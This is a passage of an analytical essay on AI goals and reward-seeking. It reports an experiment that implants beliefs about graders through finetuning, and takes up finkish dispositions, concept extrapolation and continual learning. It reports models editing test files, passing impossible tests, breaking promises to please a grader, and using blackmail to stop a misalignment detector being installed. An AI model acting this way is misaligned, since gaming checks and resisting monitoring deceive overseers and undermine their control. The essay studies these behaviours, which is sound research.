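On the short Python tasks, the average difference in list comprehensions in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood Research already had the impression that training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply. In most of the other tasks, the cheating models also sided with the grader more than the original models did, but Kimi's results were unclear or reversed in the promise-breaking tasks. In those tasks, Kimi almost never wrote code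 that recovers from errors, whatever it had read, so the estimates for that feature were very uncertain.

This result bears on whether a model cheats out of narrow habit or because it pursues reward in general. A model that had only learned to edit test files would have no reason to switch to list comprehensions after reading that graders like them. gpt-oss-120b did switch, and the documents never mentioned the tricks it used to cheat. It had probably learned something more general than those tricks, although it may also have kept some narrow habits.

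### Did the finetuning reveal a tendency or create one?

The researchers measured each rate on a finetuned copy, whose weights differ from those of the original checkpoint. A frozen policy's dispositions are what it would do on each possible input, but here they changed the policy itself. The 9 percent rate shows how the original late checkpoint would have behaved if it had believed that the grader rewards honesty, but only if finetuning changed that belief and nothing else. The researchers state this assumption and say that they didn't compare the original and finetuned models on a broad set of unrelated prompts, which could have exposed other changes.

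There clearly were other changes. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises well below the rate before finetuning, even the one that had read that the grader rewards finishing. The researchers suspect that documents about honesty make honesty more prominent in the model's reasoning, whichever authority they assign it to. The contrastive design can remove an effect like this. If the documents lower the log-odds of breaking a promise by the same amount h in both copies, then h cancels:

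$$(a - h) - (b - h) = a - b$$

An effect that differs between the copies doesn't cancel. For example, reading thousands of documents about graders might teach a model to obey graders, and the gap would then reflect a tendency the finetuning created. The best evidence against this comes from comparing models that read the same documents. The early checkpoint responded weakly to them and the late one strongly. The gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to cheat responded much more than the original. Since the documents alone can't explain these differences, the differences must depend on something that already differed before the finetuning.

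That something might be the ability to learn from documents rather than a tendency to follow graders. When the researchers asked directly, all four o3 checkpoints could say what the grader preferred, and their reports of what the other authorities preferred did not improve steadily with training. Later checkpoints did bring up the documents more often in their reasoning. In ten of the 14 task sets, the share of runs that did so rose from about 1 percent to about 11 percent among the fifth of runs with the longest reasoning.

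The researchers then counted only runs in which the model had correctly recalled the documents. The grader's gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this check kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's runs in any of those ten sets, and none in several. The remaining runs were also mostly ones in which the model was already reasoning about graders, because the o3 models almost always mentioned the grader when they mentioned the documents.

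Remembering what the grader wants may be part of caring about it. The copy of gpt-oss-120b trained to please the leadership could report the leadership's preference almost every time, but after one contrastive finetuning it correctly reported the preference of EU law in only 27 percent of answers. The researchers then finetuned it again on the EU documents alone, after which its answers were always correct. In a separate analysis of the first version, 18 percent of the answers about EU law recalled both preferences but gave the leadership's. As with the robot and its broken sensor, this makes it hard to measure a belief separately from a goal.

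The finetuning could also weaken the tendency under study. In the training tasks where the authorities disagreed, the three copies with a known aim had followed their own authority 67 to 72 percent of the time. After finetuning, they did so 37 to 46 percent of the time, though each still followed its own authority about three times as often as either of the others. The models that had learned to cheat still cheated to some extent. After finetuning, gpt-oss-120b passed a deliberately impossible test 39 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the original model.

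In an earlier version of the method, the researchers repeated one finetuning five times with different samples of documents, and the final rates fell between 82 and 86 percent. The samples overlapped heavily, so fresh documents might have produced a wider spread. The researchers also searched the reasoning in about 80,000 runs for signs that a model suspected its new beliefs were fake. They found one such run, in which a model wondered whether the information about grading was a "red herring", but the search could only find suspicions that a model wrote down.

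Jose and Stastny also found that, even before any reinforcement learning, the models they had trained on documents in favour of cheating behaved worse in a test where they could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. Documents can therefore change a model's conduct in ways that have little to do with the belief they were meant to implant. Højmark and colleagues measured only how their finetuned models behaved straight away, so their results don't show how those models would respond to more training.

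The controls make it likely that the earlier and later o3 checkpoints differed in how readily they would follow a grader, but they don't establish that the later checkpoint had a tendency of exactly the measured size before finetuning.

### The researchers' reservations

Højmark and colleagues list several other limitations. They had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. If they found no reward-seeking in a new model, they would not know whether the model had none or the finetuning had failed. More capable models might also notice that someone has changed their beliefs and hide what they would otherwise do.

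The tasks were mostly short and simple, unlike the long projects in which a misaligned model could do the most harm. The evidence for a rise in reward-seeking comes from a single training run of one family of models. The models with a known aim learned it from fairly little training, so their preferences may be shallower than those a long run would produce.

The comparisons also depend on which four authorities the researchers chose. A model might follow something they didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, more strongly than any of the four. Its concept of a grader might not match the one in the documents. Models might find the documents about one authority more believable than those about another, which could distort a single gap. The researchers argue that this can't explain differences between checkpoints, but that assumes all the checkpoints find the same documents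 believable. In a rough check, the early and late checkpoints ranked the four authorities' documents in the same order of believability, though the late one rated them all slightly lower.

Models sometimes ignored what they had learned from the documents when writing code, even if they could answer questions about it correctly. The researchers suspect that this happens more often in complex tasks.

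### What kind of fact is a gap of 4.2?

A model that always followed the grader would break its promise in every run when the grader rewards finishing and in none when the grader rewards honesty. A model that always followed the leadership would do the reverse, and one that ignored both would break its promise equally often in the two conditions. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87 percent of runs when the grader rewarded finishing and 9 percent when it rewarded honesty, which is close to always following the grader. The early checkpoint's rates were 40 and 24 percent, which is closer to ignoring both, with a slight lean towards the grader.

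These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that there is no fact at all about whom the late checkpoint follows. When the researchers swapped the two authorities' preferences, its behaviour changed by 78 points in the direction we would expect if it followed the grader. But the results don't show that it has a single hidden goal either. If it did, we would expect it to side with the grader whenever it believed the two were in conflict, on every kind of task, but this gap varied with the task. The average over 14 sets of tasks gives each set equal weight, and a different weighting would produce a different number.

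The rates alone can't rule out a hidden goal, because the model may always follow the grader but sometimes fail to recall what it has read. Suppose a model recalls the documents in 80 percent of runs and then always follows the grader, and in the other runs breaks its promise half the time. It will break its promise in 90 percent of runs under one pair of beliefs and 10 percent under the other. A model that always recalls the documents, but follows the grader in only 80 percent of runs and otherwise acts at random, will produce the same two rates. The written reasoning can help separate these explanations, since it sometimes shows what the model recalled, but many runs don't mention the documents.

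On the honesty test, the claim "this checkpoint aims at the grader's approval" is close to true of the late checkpoint and mostly false of the early one. The evidence from some other tasks is mixed. There is a fact about how strongly a given copy follows its grader on a given set of tasks, and researchers can estimate it by running the copy more often. A large gap alone wouldn't confirm Turner's forecast, which also requires attempts to influence the reward signal, and this design doesn't look for those.

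The gap also leaves open whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or only to avoid further changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both kinds of model as reward-seeking, because both follow the grader as long as its verdict has consequences. To separate them, researchers could implant the belief that the grader still gives scores but nobody will use them to change the model. A model that wanted approval only to avoid being changed would then have no reason to break its promise to win the grader's approval.

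## Can a new situation create a policy's goal instead of revealing it?

To test the o3 checkpoints, Højmark and colleagues had to train them on invented documents, and this training may have created part of the tendency they wanted to measure. A policy can also change outside a test, for example if it keeps learning in its owner's home. It might then acquire a goal that it didn't have when it left the factory. Or perhaps the goal was already settled at the factory, because the policy was bound to acquire it in that home.

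### Dispositions that change when tested

A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin argued that having this disposition is not the same as it being true that the wire would conduct if a conductor touched it. He imagined a machine, the *electro-fink*, connected to a dead wire. The machine detects contact with a conductor and, in the passage that Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* quotes, makes the wire live "for the duration of the contact". The wire would therefore conduct if a conductor touched it, although it is dead as long as none does. The machine can also run in reverse and make a live wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it.

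Philosophers call a disposition *finkish* if testing for it would remove it. The lack of a disposition is finkish if testing for the disposition would create it, as with the dead wire.

David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), adds the case of a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. The sorcerer leaves the glass as it is but is ready to cast a spell to toughen it the moment anything strikes it. An identical glass with no sorcerer would break. Lewis thinks that things with the same internal make-up have the same dispositions, so the sorcerer's glass is fragile too, even though it would survive being struck. To find out what a thing is disposed to do, he would ask what would happen if it were struck and kept the property its behaviour depends on.

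A cleaning robot can be in the same position as the dead wire. The simple robot, with a sensor weight of 2 and a camera weight of 0, stops when a cloth covers its sensor. Suppose we add a learning rule to it, so that whenever the camera shows dirt and the sensor reads zero, the robot pauses and raises its camera weight to 2 before it acts. If someone hangs a cloth over the sensor, this robot scrubs, but a frozen copy made the day before the cloth was hung stops.

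Lewis's method holds the weights at 2 and 0, so it implies that the robot was not disposed to scrub until the cloth gave it the disposition. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple definition and deny that Martin's cases refute it. On their approach, a wire attached to an electro-fink is live. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, argues that nothing inside an object can be a fink for that object's own dispositions. If so, the robot's learning rule can't be a fink, because it is part of the robot. The robot would then have been disposed to scrub from the start, and the cloth would only have revealed this.

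If the engineer made the same change by remote control, she would be like the sorcerer, because an identical robot without her would stop. So whether the cloth created or revealed the disposition depends partly on whether we count the learning rule as part of the robot. People who disagree about that would still agree on every movement of the robot and its frozen copy.

### When a concept breaks

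Training may also leave incomplete a concept that a goal relies on. In Filan's 2022 interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong uses *model splintering* to mean that the concepts behind a goal stop working in a new situation, and *concept extrapolation* to mean the attempt to extend them to that situation.

Armstrong's main example is an AI trained on videos of happy people. It could learn the goal of making people happy or of making videos of happy people. The two goals coincide until the AI can produce such videos without any people. Armstrong thinks the video goal will always fit the training data best, because the data are videos. He believes the goal of making real people happy fits almost as well, and much better than goals about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, but he says he hasn't proven this.

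Which possible goals an AI has reason to distinguish can depend on what it sees later. In another of Armstrong's examples, a system learns to label pictures of either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any curve in either digit would also be enough to label the picture. If the system later sees many pictures with a zero above a one, it has a reason to separate upper from lower. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it has a reason to separate left from right.

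When a new theory replaces an old one, there may be one way to carry over an old concept or several. Armstrong says there was only one real way to carry over the concept of mass when physicists accepted relativity, while the old concept of temperature has at least two successors, a physical quantity and the feeling of warmth. He doesn't think that carrying over our concepts in this way will eventually lead us to a "true essence of human value".

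In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a similar gap in ordinary words, which he called *open texture*. If a cat grew to a gigantic size, our use of the word "cat" wouldn't settle whether it was still a cat, because nobody had such an animal in mind. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. We can make a vague word more precise, but some gaps will always remain because we can't foresee every strange case. People who met the giant cat would have to decide what to call it, as a club that has never considered guests has to decide whether to admit them.

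"Clean" has gaps of this kind. In the robot's training rooms, every floor without visible dirt was also free of germs. Then a hospital uses the robot on a floor that looks spotless but is covered in germs. There may be no answer to whether the robot was aiming for spotless floors or germ-free ones. But if its weights are frozen, they already determine whether it will mop this floor, even though the meaning of "clean" is unsettled here. Nothing that happens in the hospital will give the frozen robot a goal it lacked before. At most, it has no single goal where the two meanings differ.

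Armstrong would like an AI to notice such a split, work out the candidate goals and then either ask people which one they meant or pursue a cautious mixture. One mixture he suggests adds the logarithms of the two rewards. Suppose the AI has 100 hours, spends x of them on making people happy and the rest on making videos, and earns one unit of the matching reward per hour. It then maximises

$$\ln x + \ln(100 - x)$$

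which is highest at x = 50. If it simply added the rewards, every division of the hours would score 100, including one that left people out altogether. The logarithm prevents this, because ln x falls without limit as x approaches zero.

The AI that pursues the mixture has a definite aim, although neither of the original labels fits it. The AI that asks is a better candidate for a case where there is no fact yet about the goal. If it will adopt whichever goal a person names, then before the reply nothing makes it an AI that wants happy people or an AI that wants videos. One could object that it already had the goal of doing what people meant, and only learned from the reply what they meant. This objection is convincing if the AI also looks for other evidence of what people meant and notices when someone misspeaks, but it is much weaker if the AI adopts any goal that anyone types.

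### When a system settles its own conflicts

A system may be able to settle what its goal is without a person's answer. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, expects the first minds that people build to be a mix of improvised parts without a clear goal. Their eventual behavior would depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts when they reflect. In a comment on Soares's essay *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all*, Rob Bensinger gives the example of an AI that tries to make a lot of watery material. It then learns that water can contain ordinary hydrogen or a heavier form called deuterium, and one part of it favors the first kind while another part favors the second.

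Bensinger describes three possibilities. The AI might keep undoing its own work as its parts take turns in control. It might reflect and conclude that it really likes only heavy water. Or it might decide to put 90 percent of its resources into heavy water and 10 percent into ordinary water. He reads Soares as claiming that capable systems tend to leave the first state, but not as claiming which of the others they reach. If one part of the AI controlled it on Mondays and Tuesdays and the other part on the remaining days, each would gain by disabling the other, or both could save effort by agreeing on a compromise. Another commenter doubts that this has to happen, since people are intelligent and yet their goals often stay somewhat messy.

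The AI that chose heavy water may have changed its goal, or it may have found out what its goal had been. Bensinger thinks this distinction may be arbitrary, because a choice depends on probability multiplied by value and an outsider may be unable to separate the two. The same difficulty arose with the robot that had a broken sensor.

If the AI's reflection is a fixed calculation from the weights and the input, its result was settled before the AI began, just as the answer to a long division is settled before anyone does the sum. We could then reasonably say that the AI was already committed to heavy water without having worked it out. But a language model usually chooses its words partly by chance. Suppose engineers let it reflect 100 times from the same starting point, and it settles on heavy water 70 times and on ordinary water 30 times. The weights then fixed only a probability of about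 70 percent that it would settle on heavy water, so heavy water was not yet its aim before any of those runs.

The order of the arguments could matter too. If copies of the AI end with the same goal whichever argument they meet first, reflection has probably brought out something already in them. If the goal depends on which argument came first, the order helped to create it.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post about AI agents that keep learning, lists several things that could start such reflection. An assistant trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where it can't be all three, and may settle them by ranking one above the others. Developers may also ask for reflection, as Anthropic does when it invites Claude to consider whether it endorses its own values. A system may also change its picture of the world. The philosopher Derek Parfit,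 for example, came to think that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. According to the post, several researchers disagree that agents will question their highest goals, since an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worth reaching.

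Reflection has lasting effects only if the system keeps the result. When the late o3 checkpoint reasoned its way to siding with the grader, that reasoning was not saved after the run, and the next run started from the same weights. A frozen policy can form an aim during one run, but it has to form it again in the next, so its tendency to form that aim is fixed. With a memory, it could write down "the grader comes first" and start the next run from that conclusion.

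### When learning continues in use

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish frozen systems from three kinds that adapt. The first kind takes in information during a session and loses it when the session ends, the second also keeps notes between sessions, and the third changes its own weights. The first two are in wide use, while researchers are still working on the third for general-purpose models. In the paper's notation, the answer to an input x depends on a state z, which includes the conversation so far, the notes and the weights. A frozen system's z never changes. An adaptive system's z depends on what has happened to it, so two copies of one product can come to answer the same input differently.

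The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. By the sixth month, users are no longer using the model the developer evaluated.

The cleaning robot shows how little it can take for a new situation to create a goal. In the version with weights of 0.8 and 0.8, the score sets the probability that the robot scrubs, as before. The score is −0.2 both under a cloth and in front of a dark knot, so the robot scrubs about 45 percent of the time in either case and favours neither the floor nor the reading. The factory ships one copy to an owner who checks the floor herself and another to the landlord who only needs a log of zero readings. Both copies go on learning with a step size of 1.

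| | Owner who checks the floor | Landlord who checks the log |
|---|---|---|
| First rewarded action | Scrubs under a cloth | Bleaches a dark knot |
| New weights (sensor, camera) | 0.8 and 1.35 | 1.35 and 0.8 |
| Chance of scrubbing under a cloth | 59% | 45% |
| Chance of scrubbing a knot | 45% | 59% |

Each reward changes only one weight, because the other weight's input is zero at that moment. Further rewards of the same kind would widen the gap until one robot reliably served the floor and the other served the reading.

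In the factory, it was already true that this robot would come to serve the floor in the first home and the reading in the second. Both are dispositions to acquire a disposition. Since they lead to conflicting goals, neither can be the goal the robot had all along. There would still be no single hidden aim if we treated the robot and its learning rule as one big policy whose input is everything that has ever happened to the robot. That policy would be fixed, apart from chance, but it would serve the floor after some histories and the reading after others.

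Language models might drift for similar reasons. The post on continual learning compares a deployed agent's job to a further stage of training whose tasks nobody chose with good values in mind, and points out that people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. Seth Herd's 2025 essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that a model with lasting memory will pick up new beliefs and habits, which may in effect change its values.

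The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen expects something broader. He wrote in 2026 that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than natural selection, and that AI systems will probably go through cultural processes of their own once they are coherent and stable enough. At the time, he thought they still became incoherent in very long contexts. He also argues that some values would spread more easily than others, since an AI that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on to future copies. These are predictions, and neither writer reports an experiment in which a deployed system acquired a new goal this way.

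### An urn with two balls

An urn can serve as a toy model of how a goal might form by chance, though it does not describe how any real policy learns. The urn starts with one ball marked "outcome" and one marked "signal". Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same kind. Each draw represents an occasion on which the policy acts on one of the two aims and so strengthens it.

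The first draw is equally likely to go either way. If it is an outcome ball, the urn contains two outcome balls and one signal ball, so the next draw favours the outcome by two to one. The probability of any particular sequence of ten draws with k outcome balls is

$$\frac{k!\,(10-k)!}{11!}$$

The probability of seven outcome balls and three signal balls in one particular order is 1 in 1,320. There are 120 such orders, so the probability of that split is 120/1,320 = 1/11. Every other split also has probability 1/11, so all eleven splits, from no outcome balls to ten, are equally likely.

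As the draws continue, the share of outcome balls settles down, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. The first draw moves the share from one half to a third or two thirds, while a draw from an urn of 1,000 balls moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But given the two original balls, the share is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1.

Now suppose we fix the random draws in advance by writing down a list of numbers between 0 and 1. At each step we take an outcome ball if the next number is smaller than the current share of outcome balls, and a signal ball otherwise. If the list begins 0.62, 0.30, 0.81, the draws are signal, outcome, signal. Anyone who has the list can work out every future draw, so the final share is now settled, though hidden from anyone without the list.

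But the share an urn ends up with depends on its list as well as on the urn. Two identical urns with different lists will end up with different shares, just as two identical glasses fare differently if only one has a sorcerer. The same goes for a policy that learns with computer-generated random numbers. If we count its random seed as part of the surroundings, the policy alone doesn't determine its future. Even if we count the seed as part of the policy, it doesn't determine what users will ask or what an owner will reward.

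Watching the draws would never show that the urn's share was open at the start. Imagine a second device that picks a hidden share θ at random before the first draw, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and then produces an outcome ball with probability θ each time. The probability of a sequence of ten draws with k outcome balls is

$$\int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{10-k}\, d\theta = \frac{k!\,(10-k)!}{11!}$$

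This is the same as for the urn, and the match holds for any number of draws. The two devices' records are therefore statistically identical, even though one had a hidden tendency from the beginning and the other acquired its tendency along the way.

We could tell the urn and the second device apart by copying them. If we copy the second device after it has picked its hidden share, all the copies settle on the same value. If we copy the urn at the start and draw from each copy separately, the final shares of two copies will differ by a third on average. A tendency can also be partly formed, because copies of the urn differ less when we make them later. If the first ten draws split evenly, the final shares of copies made at that point have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, compared with 29 for copies of the untouched urn. After 1,000 evenly split draws, it is under 2 points.

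Engineers can copy policies, so they can run a similar experiment. The training results described earlier are mixed. The CoinRun agents behaved alike whatever their random seed, which would be very surprising if training worked like a fair urn. The models that claimed to be Hitler at widely different rates look more like copies of an urn. Both experiments concern training before release, and the policies did not keep learning during the tests.

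### What tests before release can show

It is reasonable to say there is "no fact yet" about a system's goal if the system can keep what it learns, in its weights or in a memory, and if the experiences it is likely to have could lead it to different goals. A learning robot that would come to serve the floor in every home it might plausibly enter meets only the first condition. It may not have that goal yet, but there is already a fact about which goal it will have.

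| System | Can a lasting goal form after release? | What a test before release can show |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | How it responds to the inputs tested, for as long as it is in use |
| Adapts only within a session | No, but an aim can form and vanish within one session | The same, if the tests include long sessions |
| Keeps notes between sessions | Yes, in the notes | How it behaves with the notes that the testers gave it |
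| Changes its own weights | Yes | How the released version behaves, and how copies develop under the experiences that testers chose |

For the last two kinds, covering the sensor once in the factory is not enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running copies of a system through many simulated histories before release to estimate how likely it is to develop undesirable tendencies. They would then forecast how each deployed copy will develop from what happens to it. They warn that some systems may be very hard to forecast, as some dynamical systems are, and suggest that developers design learning systems with this kind of testing in mind.

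The simulated histories have to resemble real ones. If the engineer puts 100 copies of the robot in homes where the owner checks the floor, all 100 may come to serve the floor, and she will have learned nothing about the landlord. A language model's history is much harder to imitate. The post on continual learning points out that testers could invent a memory as large as a real one, but it would probably lack the chains of cause and effect that months of use produce. Testers could also examine copies at regular intervals after release, but this takes more work and finds a new goal only once it has begun to form.
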